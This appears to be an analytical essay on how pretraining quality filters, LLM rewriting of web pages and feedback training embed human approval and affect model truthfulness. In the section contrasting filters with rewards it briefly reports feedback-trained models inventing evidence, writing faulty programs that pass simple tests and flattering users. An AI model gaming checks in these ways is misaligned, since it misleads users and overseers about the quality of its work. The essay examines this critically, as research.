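Su and colleagues went beyond filtering web pages and had a chat model, Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct, rewrite them for pretraining. The model's output makes up 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in their corpus, Nemotron-CC, or about 30%. In a smaller, high-quality version of the corpus, the share is about 45%.

| Original pages | What the model wrote | Tokens written |
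|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring | Wikipedia-style text | 336 billion |
| High-scoring | Questions with answers | 500 billion |
| High-scoring | Wikipedia-style text | 373 billion |
| High-scoring | Passages of extracted knowledge | 304 billion |
| High-scoring | Lists of key information | 203 billion |
| High-scoring | Condensed passages | 158 billion |

The low-scoring pages were full of noise and errors, which Su and colleagues hoped to remove by rewriting them. High-scoring pages were scarce, so they rewrote those too, which let a model train on the same facts in different words.

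Feedback training affects pretraining data more directly through rewriting than through filtering, because the rewriter generates every word. A model pretrained on the rewritten text learns to predict the output of a model that developers had already trained to be a good assistant. The original page still limits what the rewriter can write, and Su and colleagues instructed it to preserve facts and concrete details such as numbers, but they did not check whether it did.

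Su and colleagues found that replacing low-scoring pages with rewritten versions raised a model's average score on ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0, but lowered its MMLU score from 48.2 to 47.1. They suggest that the slight drops on some tests may be a sign that the rewriting introduced misinformation. A rewriter might mistake an unusual but correct claim on a clumsily written page for one of the errors it is supposed to remove, and replace it with the familiar view.

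Even an accurate rewrite can change how certain a claim sounds. One example published by Su and colleagues is a multiple-choice question about what flossing prevents, with "both" cavities and gum disease as the correct answer. A reader of the original page could see who was making the claim and how well they supported it. The question keeps only the claim and presents it as fact.

Rewriting could also help unpopular corrections. A filter that selects for tidy prose would drop a nurse's badly written but accurate post, whereas a rewriter can put the same information into the style that filters select for. Rewriting true and false pages alike would remove the advantage that well-written errors had over badly written corrections. Nemotron-CC's developers rewrote about 400 billion tokens of low-scoring text that a stricter filter would have discarded.

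Reflection used rewriting mainly in Beam's midtraining, which covered 950 billion tokens after 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining. New material made up 90% of the first and larger stage of midtraining. Open models produced much of it by turning real documents, such as scientific papers and textbooks, into problems, worked solutions and tutorials. Reflection used several models so that no single model's patterns would dominate. Where possible, it checked the results against answers in the source, by calculation or by running code, while other models judged the accuracy of tutorials. These checks are much stronger for a calculation than for a claim about diet or history, where a model judge may make the same mistakes as the rewriter.

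A model judge may also overrate text that resembles its own. *UDA* (2025) reviews evidence that some models overrate their own answers while others underrate theirs, and that larger models often overrate theirs more. Su and colleagues scored their pages before rewriting them, so the judges' ratings did not directly favour the rewritten text. But any recent web crawl contains pages written with chatbots, and a judge that favours such prose will select more of it to train the next model.

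## What quality scores measure: truth, style or usefulness

Developers call the output of all these filters a quality score, but they disagree on what quality means. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier papers used the word for fluent language, long texts, or informative text that reads like a textbook. None of these definitions requires a text to be true. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) found that language models could label pages inconsistently when asked about overall quality, so it used narrower questions, such as how educational a page was.

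At least four different things go by the name.

| Sense of quality | What settles it | Use in data selection |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Votes, stars or links from a crowd | WebText's 3-karma rule |
| Acceptance | Editors, reviewers or prize juries | Wikipedia and books as reference sets |
| Reliability | Whether the claims are true | Seldom measured |
| Usefulness | Whether models trained on the text do better | DCLM's comparisons of filters |

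A text can have one of these four qualities without the others. Code from starred GitHub projects is popular, yet two teams found that training on it produced worse models than training on code in general. An outdated medical textbook satisfied its editors but is now wrong in places. A bus timetable may be reliable but teach a model almost nothing. Reliability matters most to anyone who hopes to use a model to check popular beliefs.

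### Reliable news, good essays and prize-winning books

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier and compared its scores with three human standards. For reliability, they used existing factual ratings of news outlets. The classifier's scores for about 9,900 articles from reliable outlets did not differ significantly from its scores for about 7,700 articles from unreliable ones (p = 0.085).

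With so many articles, any difference in how the filter treats the two groups must be small, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is none. Their Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the cut-off at which the shares of the two groups scoring above it differ most. For samples of this size, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of about 2 percentage points, so the keep rates for reliable and unreliable outlets in this sample differ by no more than about 2 points at any cut-off. A filter that keeps 60% of the articles from reliable outlets also keeps at least 58% of the others, which improves the ratio of reliable to unreliable articles by 3% at most. The gap could be important only at a very strict cut-off, since keeping 3% of one group and 1% of the other would triple the ratio.

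The ratings describe whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish many accurate articles, such as football results. Both groups also write in the style of news, which this classifier favours. The classifier might do better at separating a medical encyclopedia from advertisements for miracle cures. But the result does show that, among texts that all look like journalism, the score carries almost no information about how reliable the publisher is.

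Quality scores were also only weakly related to essay grades. Gururangan and colleagues scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language, and found a correlation of 0.12 with the examiners' grades, which accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in scores. The essay question mattered far more. Essays about whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experiences, scored about 70 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100 than essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are.

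Their third standard was the Pulitzer Prize. Scores for winning books varied with genre, and the filter scored poetry and plays lower than nonfiction, novels and even amateur fan fiction. Winning the prize made little difference to a book's score unless the book also resembled the prose in the reference set.

### Whose writing scores well

If the score doesn't follow reliability or good writing, it may follow the background of the writer. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They averaged the scores by school and, for 968 of the schools, estimated how much each feature of the school and its surroundings mattered when the others stayed the same. A school's average score rose by one point for each of these differences:

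- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more local adults with a university degree
- twice the local home values
- four times as many students

Each effect is modest, but they add up. The estimates put a school in a wholly urban county about 12 points ahead of one in a wholly rural county if the urban school has four times as many students and its neighbourhood has 60% graduates instead of 20% and homes worth four times as much. All the measured features together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and subject could matter more than any of them. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

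Nobody checked whether the articles from richer areas were more accurate. The filter's preference for them can still affect how useful a model is for checking popular beliefs, because people in different places know different things. If farmers have learned that a common belief about soil is wrong, but write mainly for small rural publications, the filter will remove their correction somewhat more often than it removes the belief.

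The filter is old, and developers have since changed their reference sets and how they label pages. No one seems to have published a repeat of the news test on the classifiers behind DCLM or FineWeb-Edu. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the school newspaper study and one from 2024 on what quality filters exclude.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers more filters, but not much newer ones. It uses the pages on which 10.3 million websites describe their creators. When the researchers removed the tenth of pages that a rebuilt GPT-3 filter scored lowest, they lost 33% of home inspectors' pages. When they kept only the highest-scoring tenth, they retained 38% of news correspondents' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, but scores were not significantly related to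 a country's economic output. All the filters tended to favour individuals' pages over organisations', although the researchers had expected professional editing to help organisations.

Subject matter explains much of this. Classifiers trained on pages linked on Reddit or cited in Wikipedia favoured news, while those trained on Wikipedia itself favoured science and entertainment. Scores also depended on the method. One filter was a classifier trained on Wikipedia, and another measured how predictable a page was to a small language model trained on Wikipedia. Their average scores for 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38, so two developers who both used Wikipedia as their standard of quality could keep quite different pages.

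*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested how newer filters treat African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English used by many African Americans. Most of the 16 filters were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than text in African American Language. An automatic classifier assigned 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb to African American Language, but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of the share. The exact figures are doubtful, because human readers of another corpus found no identifiable features of the variety in more than half of the texts they checked. A corpus of lessons would also contain little everyday speech, whichever filter was used. Still, a true statement written in African American Language presumably has a poor chance of being kept.

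### The same content in encyclopedia style

Comparing groups of writers can't fully separate style from content, since the groups also write about different things. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz came closer by having pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia and comparing each page with its rewritten version. The rewriting raised scores enough to move some rejected pages above the threshold. This rise roughly measures the effect of style alone, at least where the rewriting model left the information unchanged.

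Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz repeated the comparison with 20,000 pages in each of 26 subject categories, and rewriting raised the average score in every one. In books and literature, about three quarters of the rewritten pages scored close to or above the median for the originals. Even at the stricter threshold of 4, about 1% of pages still passed only after rewriting.

An approval signal is better evidence when it is hard to fake. A writer has to work hard to gain the respect of other chemists, but can get a chatbot to rewrite a sales pitch as an encyclopedia article with almost no effort. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people with an agenda could use such rewriting to get their claims into training data.

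Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked whether the problem comes from the small classifier or from the language model it imitates, Llama 3.1. Three master's students each rated the same 100 pages using the written criteria given to Llama 3.1. On a scale from 0 to 5, their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that much of the problem starts with Llama 3.1.

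This result is hard to generalise because the researchers picked the pages whose scores had changed most when rewritten, where style had an unusually large effect. They also sampled evenly across the judge's scores, although high scores are rare on the web and many of them will therefore be overestimates. Human ratings of such a sample would probably be lower even if the judge overrated and underrated pages equally often in general. The gap on ordinary pages could be much smaller than 0.77.

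### Pages that people would have chosen

Human judgment, the standard for filters in these comparisons, may be the wrong one for choosing training data. While building DCLM, Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to label 499 web pages as good or bad for training a language model. Three annotators judged each page, and the majority label was used. On average, two annotators agreed on a page 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. All three agreed on 281 pages.

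The instructions told annotators to judge usefulness and encouraged them to look at the tests the models would face, but did not tell them to judge whether a page was true. One example of a bad page listed the telephone numbers and schedule of a prayer line, and this information may well have been correct. One example of a good page was a bland article on the pros and cons of travel books, which states that most of them are in black and white.

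Li and colleagues then checked how well various filters reproduced the annotators' verdicts. The filter that prompts a language model about each page came closest. Given one page that the annotators had approved and one that they had rejected, it scored the approved page higher about 82% of the time. Among the fastText classifiers, the ones that led to the best and the worst models both did so about 73% of the time. But the model trained on the language-model filter's selection scored about 28.5 on the usual 22 tasks, while several of the classifiers led to models that scored above 31.

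On individual tests, closer agreement with the annotators sometimes went with better results and sometimes with worse ones, and the relationship was never strong. The experiment used small models and a limited number of filters, but it suggests that even people who build language models for a living can't reliably pick out useful pages by reading them. Li and colleagues suspect that human curators would choose too uniform a collection. Someone judging one page at a time can't tell whether the corpus already holds many similar pages.

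Nait Saada and colleagues propose a definition of quality that needs no human verdict on any page. Let $L(A \to B)$ be the error that a model makes in predicting text from collection $B$ after training on collection $A$. Collection $A$ is better than $B$ if

$$L(A \to B) \le L(B \to B)$$

so that training on $A$ prepares a model for $B$ at least as well as training on $B$ itself. This sounds impossible, but messy text can be so hard to learn from that cleaner text teaches the language faster. To test the definition, they scrambled the order of the tokens in varying shares of a corpus. Models trained on less scrambled text usually did better even at predicting the more scrambled text. When they ranked text by a quality classifier's score instead, no such pattern appeared. They conclude that the score mostly reflects similarity of style or subject, and that developers should see this kind of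 filter only as a way to match the training text to the tests.

### Choosing filters by test results

Matching the tests may be a strength. Developers keep a filter if models trained on the text it selects do better on tests with answer keys, and drop it if they do worse, however much people like the text. The final decision therefore doesn't rest with Reddit voters, who know little chemistry, or with model judges, which give higher scores to text with headings.

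Chemists have similarly studied many plants because folk medicine used them. The evidence that a resulting drug works comes from its clinical trial rather than from folk belief, because the drug could have failed the trial. Researchers may use approval signals in the same way, to choose which text to try, and then decide whether to keep it based on tests.

Developers sometimes reject admired text because another choice leads to better test results. For this reason, Li and colleagues passed over links, Wikipedia and the filter that agreed best with their own annotators. Reddit votes would not have influenced DCLM's final corpus if popular answers had made the models worse.

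Unlike a clinical trial of a single drug, a training experiment tests a mixture of millions of pages. A better test score shows that a filter's selection is useful overall, but some of the pages may contribute nothing and a few may do harm. The score also doesn't show whether the filter kept the right pages on any one question.

The number of experiments also limits how much they can correct. Li and colleagues ran 416. Even if each had tested a different filter, picking the best would provide less than nine bits of information, which is enough to rule out many bad filters but far too little to correct how a filter classifies billions of pages.

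### Selecting pages by closeness to the tests

A developer could avoid this bottleneck by using standard tests for models, called benchmarks, to choose individual pages. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) does this with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR).

1. They turn practice questions from the benchmarks, and a sample of 10 million web pages, into lists of numbers that place texts on similar subjects close together.
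2. Each practice question ranks all the sampled pages by closeness. A page's score is the best rank that any question gives it.
3. They train a fastText classifier to recognise the top tenth of these pages, run it over the whole pool, and keep the highest-scoring 10% of the text.

No voter or model judge rates a page at any step. Mizrahi and colleagues first targeted ten standard benchmarks with the method, including MMLU and ARC, and trained over 500 models to compare it with other filters. Models trained on the data it selected needed about half as much computation to reach the same accuracy on those tests as models trained on data from DCLM's filter. They then targeted 39 others instead. The table gives average scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

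| What the filter aimed at | Ten standard tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| The ten standard tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's reference set | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The filter aimed at the ten tests scored highest of the three on those tests but lowest on the other 39. Mizrahi and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, as Gao had with strict filters. The score of 46.4 is slightly inflated because that filter used the same benchmark questions the model was later tested on, though in a separate check this kind of overlap made almost no difference.

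Selecting text to suit a single test can have much stronger effects. A model trained on text close to a test of everyday physical know-how scored 27% on MMLU, barely above guessing, while one trained on text close to MMLU's own practice questions scored 53%. Both filters are presented as selecting good pages, but for different purposes. Targeting some tests does not always lower scores on others. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a targeted filter raised a small model's average from 61.2 to 64.5 on the targeted tests and from 45.8 to 46.8 on other tests, compared with random selection. An older selection method hardly helped on the targeted tests and lowered the average on the others by 4 points.

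Mizrahi and colleagues also used their method to look for pages similar to various admired sources. The results show that how much a source is admired matters little by this standard. The scores below are for 7-billion-parameter models on the ten standard tests after a shorter training run.

| Pages closest to | Average score |
|---|---|
| No target, unfiltered text | 56.0 |
| GitHub code | 52.3 |
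| Papers on arXiv | 52.6 |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| DCLM's reference set | 60.2 |
| A set of mathematics questions | 60.4 |
| The 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 |

Editors and experts have accepted Wikipedia's articles and many of the papers on arXiv, but text resembling them was no better than unfiltered text, and sometimes worse. DCLM's reference set did well, and so did a set of mathematics questions selected without Reddit votes. Both sets consist largely of questions with answers, as most tests do. This is further evidence that the forum's question-and-answer format may have helped DCLM more than its voters' preferences did.

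BETR scores each page by how close it is to test questions, without checking it against the answers. A page that repeats a popular mistake about vaccines covers the same subject as a page that corrects it, in much the same vocabulary, so both are probably about equally close to an exam question on vaccines. BETR should therefore make both more likely to be kept. As with any other filter, developers use the answer keys only later, when they compare the finished models.

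### What the tests leave out

An answer key is a human judgment too. Mizrahi and colleagues justify targeting a wide range of benchmarks because these capture people's judgments about which tasks are useful. These people are mostly researchers and examiners, so benchmark scores are closer to a measure of expert acceptance than of popularity. This makes some tests more independent of popular opinion, since anyone can recalculate the answer to an arithmetic problem and physics examiners don't decide answers by vote.

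Other answer keys are based on lay judgment. According to Deas and colleagues, the tests of language understanding that guide data selection draw on sources such as video captions as well as academic exams. In a test of common sense, the right answer is more or less what most people would find obvious. A filter that outperforms others on such a test may do so by making the model agree with ordinary people. That agreement is useful for predicting what happens when someone drops a glass, but not for finding out where ordinary people are wrong.

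Unlike TruthfulQA, the ten standard tests that Mizrahi and colleagues used are not designed to catch popular misconceptions. An average test score can therefore hide the same damage that a corpus's average accuracy can. If the popular answer is wrong on 50 of a test's 1,000 questions, a model trained with a new filter could get 10 fewer of those 50 right and 19 more of the rest, and the filter would still look like an improvement worth keeping.

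Many subjects have no benchmark. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) sorts web text by region of the world and cultural topic. It finds text for every combination it examined, but no benchmark for 21% of them. A filter could discard most of the text about, say, one region's funeral customs without lowering any benchmark score. Whether a corpus counts as high-quality can also depend on the test. Seto and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as the high-quality corpus in one experiment and as the low-quality corpus in another, where the test was a Chinese exam on topics that FineWeb-Edu covers less well.

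Even where tests exist, models trained on very different corpora can score equally well. The filter aimed at the 39 other benchmarks and DCLM's filter produced almost equally good models, yet they agreed on only 32% of the pages they ranked in the top tenth. The scores gave no reason to prefer either selection, so any other differences between the two, including whose opinions they favoured, depended on which filter was used.

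Larger models may be less affected by this, because milder filters seem to work better for them. Reflection's experiment also suggested this about filters, and Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best share of text to keep rose from about 3% for small training runs to about 30% for runs with a thousand times as much computation.

Tests give developers the least guidance on open questions, where experts disagree or the evidence is still coming in. Test writers avoid such questions because they have no agreed answer. These are also questions on which someone might most want a second opinion that doesn't just repeat the popular view. If a filter keeps the popular side of a dispute about diet and drops most of the other side, a developer who looks only at test scores won't find out.

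## How selecting texts differs from rewarding answers

Like a filter that drops one side of a dispute about diet, feedback training can bias a model's answers, by teaching it to tell each user what that user already believes. In both cases people's approval influences what the model says, but there are four reasons to think that selecting texts harms a model's independence less than rewarding its answers:

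1. A filter keeps or drops whole documents, while a rater can reward a single claim.
2. A filter chooses from a fixed pool of existing text, while feedback training can reward an answer that nobody has ever written.
3. A filter doesn't respond to what the model says, so the model can't learn to please it.
4. A filter can shift the text only so far, and its keep rate sets the limit.

### Whole documents from a fixed pool

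Suppose readers upvote a page about back pain because its tone is comforting. A filter that follows their votes selects the whole page, including the anatomy, the dosages and perhaps an admission that most treatments do little, even though the readers may not have cared about any of these. In contrast, a rater who has asked a model whether a treatment works may be choosing between two answers that differ only in whether they say yes or no.

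This difference shrinks as documents get shorter. Dolma treats every Reddit comment as a separate document, and a 500-character comment may contain only one claim, so a vote on the comment is nearly a vote on the claim. But a corpus is mostly web pages, and a typical page contains dozens of claims.

A filter selects from a fixed pool of texts, so it can favour only misleading pages that already exist. Feedback training, by contrast, can produce new ways of misleading people. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, it led a model to invent evidence and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

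*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early study of feedback training, casts some doubt on this contrast. It suggests that such training may behave much like rejection sampling, in which many answers are drawn from the starting model and those that score well are kept. If so, feedback training also selects from a pool, namely the answers the starting model might give. That pool is far larger than the web and includes text that no web page contains, such as praise for a user's unpublished essay. Developers have also begun to add to the pool that pretraining filters select from by having chat models rewrite web pages, as in Nemotron-CC.

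During feedback training, the score for each answer changes how the model answers next, so answers that exploit raters' weaknesses become more common. Web pages don't change in response to a filter during a training run. Developers do change their filters after testing the resulting models, but perhaps only a few hundred times in a project, whereas the main reinforcement-learning run in the *Beam Model Technical Report* generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks, though many were attempts to solve coding and mathematics tasks rather than to please raters.

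### How far a filter can shift the text

Let $p(x)$ be the share of the pool made up of documents of kind $x$, and suppose a filter keeps such a document with probability $a(x)$. If its overall keep rate is $k$, then

$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{k} \le \frac{p(x)}{k}$$

because no probability exceeds 1. The usual measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It averages the logarithm of the change over the kept documents:

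$$D = \sum_x p_{\text{kept}}(x)\,\log_2\frac{p_{\text{kept}}(x)}{p(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{k}$$

A plain cut-off reaches this limit exactly, since $a(x) = 1$ for every document it keeps. A filter that keeps 10% of documents therefore shifts the text distribution by 3.3 bits per document.

OpenAI kept about 1.3% of the data for GPT-3, according to Gao, which limits the shift to 6.3 bits. The shift was probably smaller, because OpenAI's rule was partly random. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the report on GPT-3, gives the strictness setting as $\alpha = 9$, at which a page with a score of 0.9 had only a 42% chance of being kept. If that was typical of the surviving pages, the shift was about 5 bits. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates in a separate step, and if the 1.3% reflects that step too, the classifier contributed even less.

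The simplest way to reward answers is to draw $n$ answers from a model, score them and keep the best. This shifts the model's answers by at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. Researchers had often treated this formula as exact, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit. It is nearly exact when every possible answer is individually improbable, as long answers are, so that the same one rarely comes up twice. It can be far too high when there are few possible answers. If a model says yes or no with equal probability and raters prefer yes, the shift can't exceed one bit, however large $n$ is.

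The table gives the number of answers at which the two limits match.

| Keep rate | Example | Limit for the filter, bits per document | Matching number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Beam's English web text | 1.2 | 5 |
| 10% | DCLM | 3.3 | 26 |
| 7% | The last part of DCLM's largest run | 3.8 | 38 |
| 1.3% | GPT-3 | 6.3 | 208 |

A filter that keeps the top tenth of documents is stricter than choosing the best of ten answers. The filter never keeps a document outside the top tenth, but the best of ten random answers falls outside the top tenth of possible answers 35% of the time. With 26 answers, the figure is 6%.

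Reinforcement learning, the usual form of feedback training, can move a model much further. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. They then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller ones. Picking the best of 60,000 answers gave a KL divergence, a measure of how far the output distribution had shifted from the starting model's, of about 10 nats, or 14 bits. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence, which grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no penalty for it.

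In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, feedback training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on $e^{\beta r}$, and harder training can raise that factor until the answer is almost certain. An answer that the base model gives once in a million times could become the usual answer after training, a shift of about 20 bits on that prompt. By contrast, a filter that keeps 10% of pages could raise a one-in-a-million kind of page to one in 100,000 at most.

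### What the bit counts leave out

These figures aren't fully comparable, because one concerns documents and the other concerns answers to a prompt. A filter that keeps 10% of pages chooses among pages on all subjects, so much of its 3.3 bits goes toward favoring explanations over shop listings. When raters choose the best of 26 answers to one question, the answers all have roughly the same subject, so the whole shift reflects what the raters preferred about the answer they chose. The same number of bits can therefore affect a disputed claim much more in feedback training.

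The filter's limit is also an average over the corpus. For a particular subject, it depends on the keep rate for pages about that subject. If the filter keeps only one page in a thousand about a rare disease, the remaining text on that disease may have shifted by up to 10 bits.

The limit applies to what a filter promotes but puts almost no constraint on what it removes, which is a more serious problem. If a correction appears on one page in a million and a filter drops exactly those pages, the corpus shifts by only about 0.0000014 bits, but the correction is gone. Feedback training, in the ideal formula, multiplies every answer's probability by a number greater than zero, so it can make an answer very rare but can't eliminate it. Selection is the greater threat in this respect, because a model can't reproduce information that it never trained on and can't infer.

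Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimisation methods, because a large change can be unrelated to the reward and a tiny, well-aimed one can alter behaviour a great deal. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they plotted the imitation score against the real score it was meant to imitate. With both methods, the real score rose at first and later fell while the imitation score kept rising. Strict filtering produced a similar decline in Gao's earlier study of web text.

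### Stronger forms of selection

When filters run in sequence, their keep rates multiply, so their limits in bits add up. Beam's cleaning rules (a keep rate of 32%) and quality classifier (45%) together kept 14% of the deduplicated English web text, for a shift of 2.8 bits. Reflection chose the cleaning rules partly by a model judge's scores. It searched for simple rules that raised the average score of the surviving text the most for each token removed, and its staff inspected the text that the leading candidates would discard.

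Repetition can push the limit higher. If pages appear different numbers of times, the limit becomes

$$\log_2\frac{\text{largest number of copies}}{\text{average number of copies}}$$

where the average includes discarded pages as zero copies. Beam's developers repeated the retained web text about 1.5 times on average and the best of it about twice, which raises the limit for both stages together to 3.2 bits. Olmo 3's best pages can appear seven times, so in a topic that averages one copy per page, repetition alone allows 2.8 bits.

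A bit count also omits when the text appears in training. Li and colleagues used their strictest filter near the end of training, and developers generally save their most carefully chosen text for late stages because they expect it to have a large effect. Text that reflects approval most strongly may therefore have more influence than its share of the tokens suggests.

Preferences can also pass from one generation of filters to the next. When Reflection chose pages for a language model to label for Beam's classifier, it favoured pages that an older classifier had given middling or high scores. The language model therefore labelled fewer of the pages that the older classifier had rated lowest. Reflection limited this effect by drawing part of the sample in the web's natural proportions. The language model was presumably pretrained on filtered text too, so a preference for tidy explanations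 could grow stronger from one model to the next. The shifts don't simply accumulate, though, because developers can return to the original crawl, which still contains the pages that earlier filters rejected.

### Approval before any filter

Even an unfiltered corpus would reflect approval, because people write for an audience. A journalist writes what an editor will accept, and a shop words its pages to rank highly in search engines. A blogger may drop a subject that nobody reads about, and an unpopular correction may be missing from the web because its author expected no readers. Nobody can calculate a keep rate for this selection, because there is no record of the pages people decided not to write.

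Readers also affect how often a text appears. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that popular items are duplicated more often on the web. This complicates the paper's attempt to predict popularity with a language model, because the model might recognise a popular item from pretraining instead of judging its text. Deduplication removes many of these copies but leaves the pages that discuss or paraphrase the item.

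If selecting training texts by popularity or approval is enough to destroy a model's independence from lay approval, human experts aren't independent of it either. A medical student's textbooks come from publishers who wanted to sell them, and their authors revised them to please editors and teachers. Public interest also affects which diseases get research money, and therefore how much the textbooks can report about each one. Probably no one who learns from published writing can be causally independent of lay approval in the strict sense.

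A medical student's education also depends on approval, but unlike the model's, it includes expert selection and direct contact with the subject, both of which can correct a popular error. Most of the people who choose a medical curriculum know medicine, so their approval is better evidence than that of Reddit voters. Examiners correct the student's mistakes individually. The student also goes on to treat patients, some of whom fail to recover after a treatment that everyone recommended. A base model only reads about such failures, although it can read about many more of them than any physician will see.

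### The same votes as a filter and as a reward

DCLM's classifier learned from highly voted Reddit answers, but it probably learned little about what the voters preferred. Scott and Roberts (2026) turned Reddit votes into a reward in *KARMA*. They collected about 400,000 comments and labelled a comment a success if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. A one-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict these labels from the conversation text and was right 71% of the time. Because the reward model compared comments with other comments, it had to learn something about what voters prefer.

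Scott and Roberts then trained six language models to write replies that this reward model scored highly. They did this once with ordinary chatbot prompts and once with Reddit conversations. The table shows the results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, where scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Before | Karma reward, ordinary prompts | Karma reward, Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
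| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

With ordinary prompts, all six models became less truthful, although this training included no Reddit text. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself conflicts with accuracy. General damage from the training is a less likely cause, since scores on the MMLU exam fell by at most one percentage point. A comparison run with a different reward would have tested this better. Scott and Roberts also say that factuality fell in every condition, but the three Pythia models scored better after training on Reddit conversations. Two of these models differ greatly in size but finished with almost identical scores, which may mean that their answers had broken down rather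 than become more truthful.

The karma reward did not consistently make the models more sycophantic. With ordinary prompts, sycophancy fell in five of the six models, though only slightly in the Pythia ones. One possible reason is that most Reddit voters are bystanders, who have less to gain from an answer that flatters the person who asked.

Votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, seem to be better evidence of correctness than votes on Reddit or Quora. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained preference models on 800,000 pairs of forum answers from each source. Both answers in a pair responded to the same post, and the higher-voted one was marked as better. On tests that pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, the model trained on Stack Exchange votes scored 62%, compared with 59% for Reddit and 58% for Quora. Guessing would score 50%. Some of this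 ability must come from the language model they started with, which could already answer many of the questions. But many Stack Exchange voters can test a solution, so it makes sense that their votes favour correct answers more.

Wang and colleagues later trained a model on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and used it in the feedback training of Alibaba's Qwen models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had already described preference models trained first on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits. Forum voters can therefore influence both which texts a model is pretrained on and how its answers are scored.

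The two experiments are compatible. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model trained on votes can identify existing correct answers. Scott and Roberts tested what happens when another model is trained to maximise a score based on votes. A score can favour the truth among existing texts and still be a poor target, because a model trained to maximise it may produce falsehoods that score even higher. This is the best reason to worry more about rewards than about filters, even when both rely on the same votes.

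### Preference scores inside pretraining

Some researchers have brought rewards into pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored every sentence or line of the training text and put a marker before it, labeling its score as good or bad. The model learned to predict all the text along with the markers. To generate text, they prompted the model with the marker for good text. This method cut the average toxicity score of a small model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and gave the best overall trade-off between better-scoring output and general ability among the methods they tested. Despite the paper's title, automatic tools supplied the scores: a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a checker of Python style.

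Unlike a filter, this method keeps disapproved text and marks it as bad, so an unpopular correction would stay in the corpus. But it marks each sentence separately. If half of all sentences count as good, asking for one good sentence shifts the generated text by up to one bit, and asking for fifty in a row could shift it by up to 50 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a filter that keeps a tenth of whole documents. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) mentions later work that got good results on toxicity by marking only a fraction of the pretraining data.

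Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) go further in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* by rewarding the model's own writing during pretraining. They cut documents into chunks of 128 tokens. For each chunk, the model being trained writes several continuations of the preceding text. A finished chat model judges these, in some versions alongside the original chunk or a rewritten one, and training favours the winner. Early in training the original or rewritten text usually wins, but as the model improves, the judge picks the model's own continuations more often. The judge rates the model's own output and is not limited to a fixed pool of texts, so premise 2 of the argument from independent education, that pretraining has no rater, is false here.

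When Tan and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a reward for factual accuracy, its average on factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6. The same chat model judged outputs in both the training and many of the tests, which probably inflated the gain. But the trained model also improved on two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA that need no judge, from 22.4 to 27.7 and from 35.9 to 42.5.

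They instruct the judge to assume that the human author's continuation is accurate and to use it as the main standard, although the judge may also rely on its own knowledge. If the original page repeats a popular mistake and the model writes the correct claim instead, the judge may mark the correct claim as an error.

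## What approval-based selection leaves in the trained model

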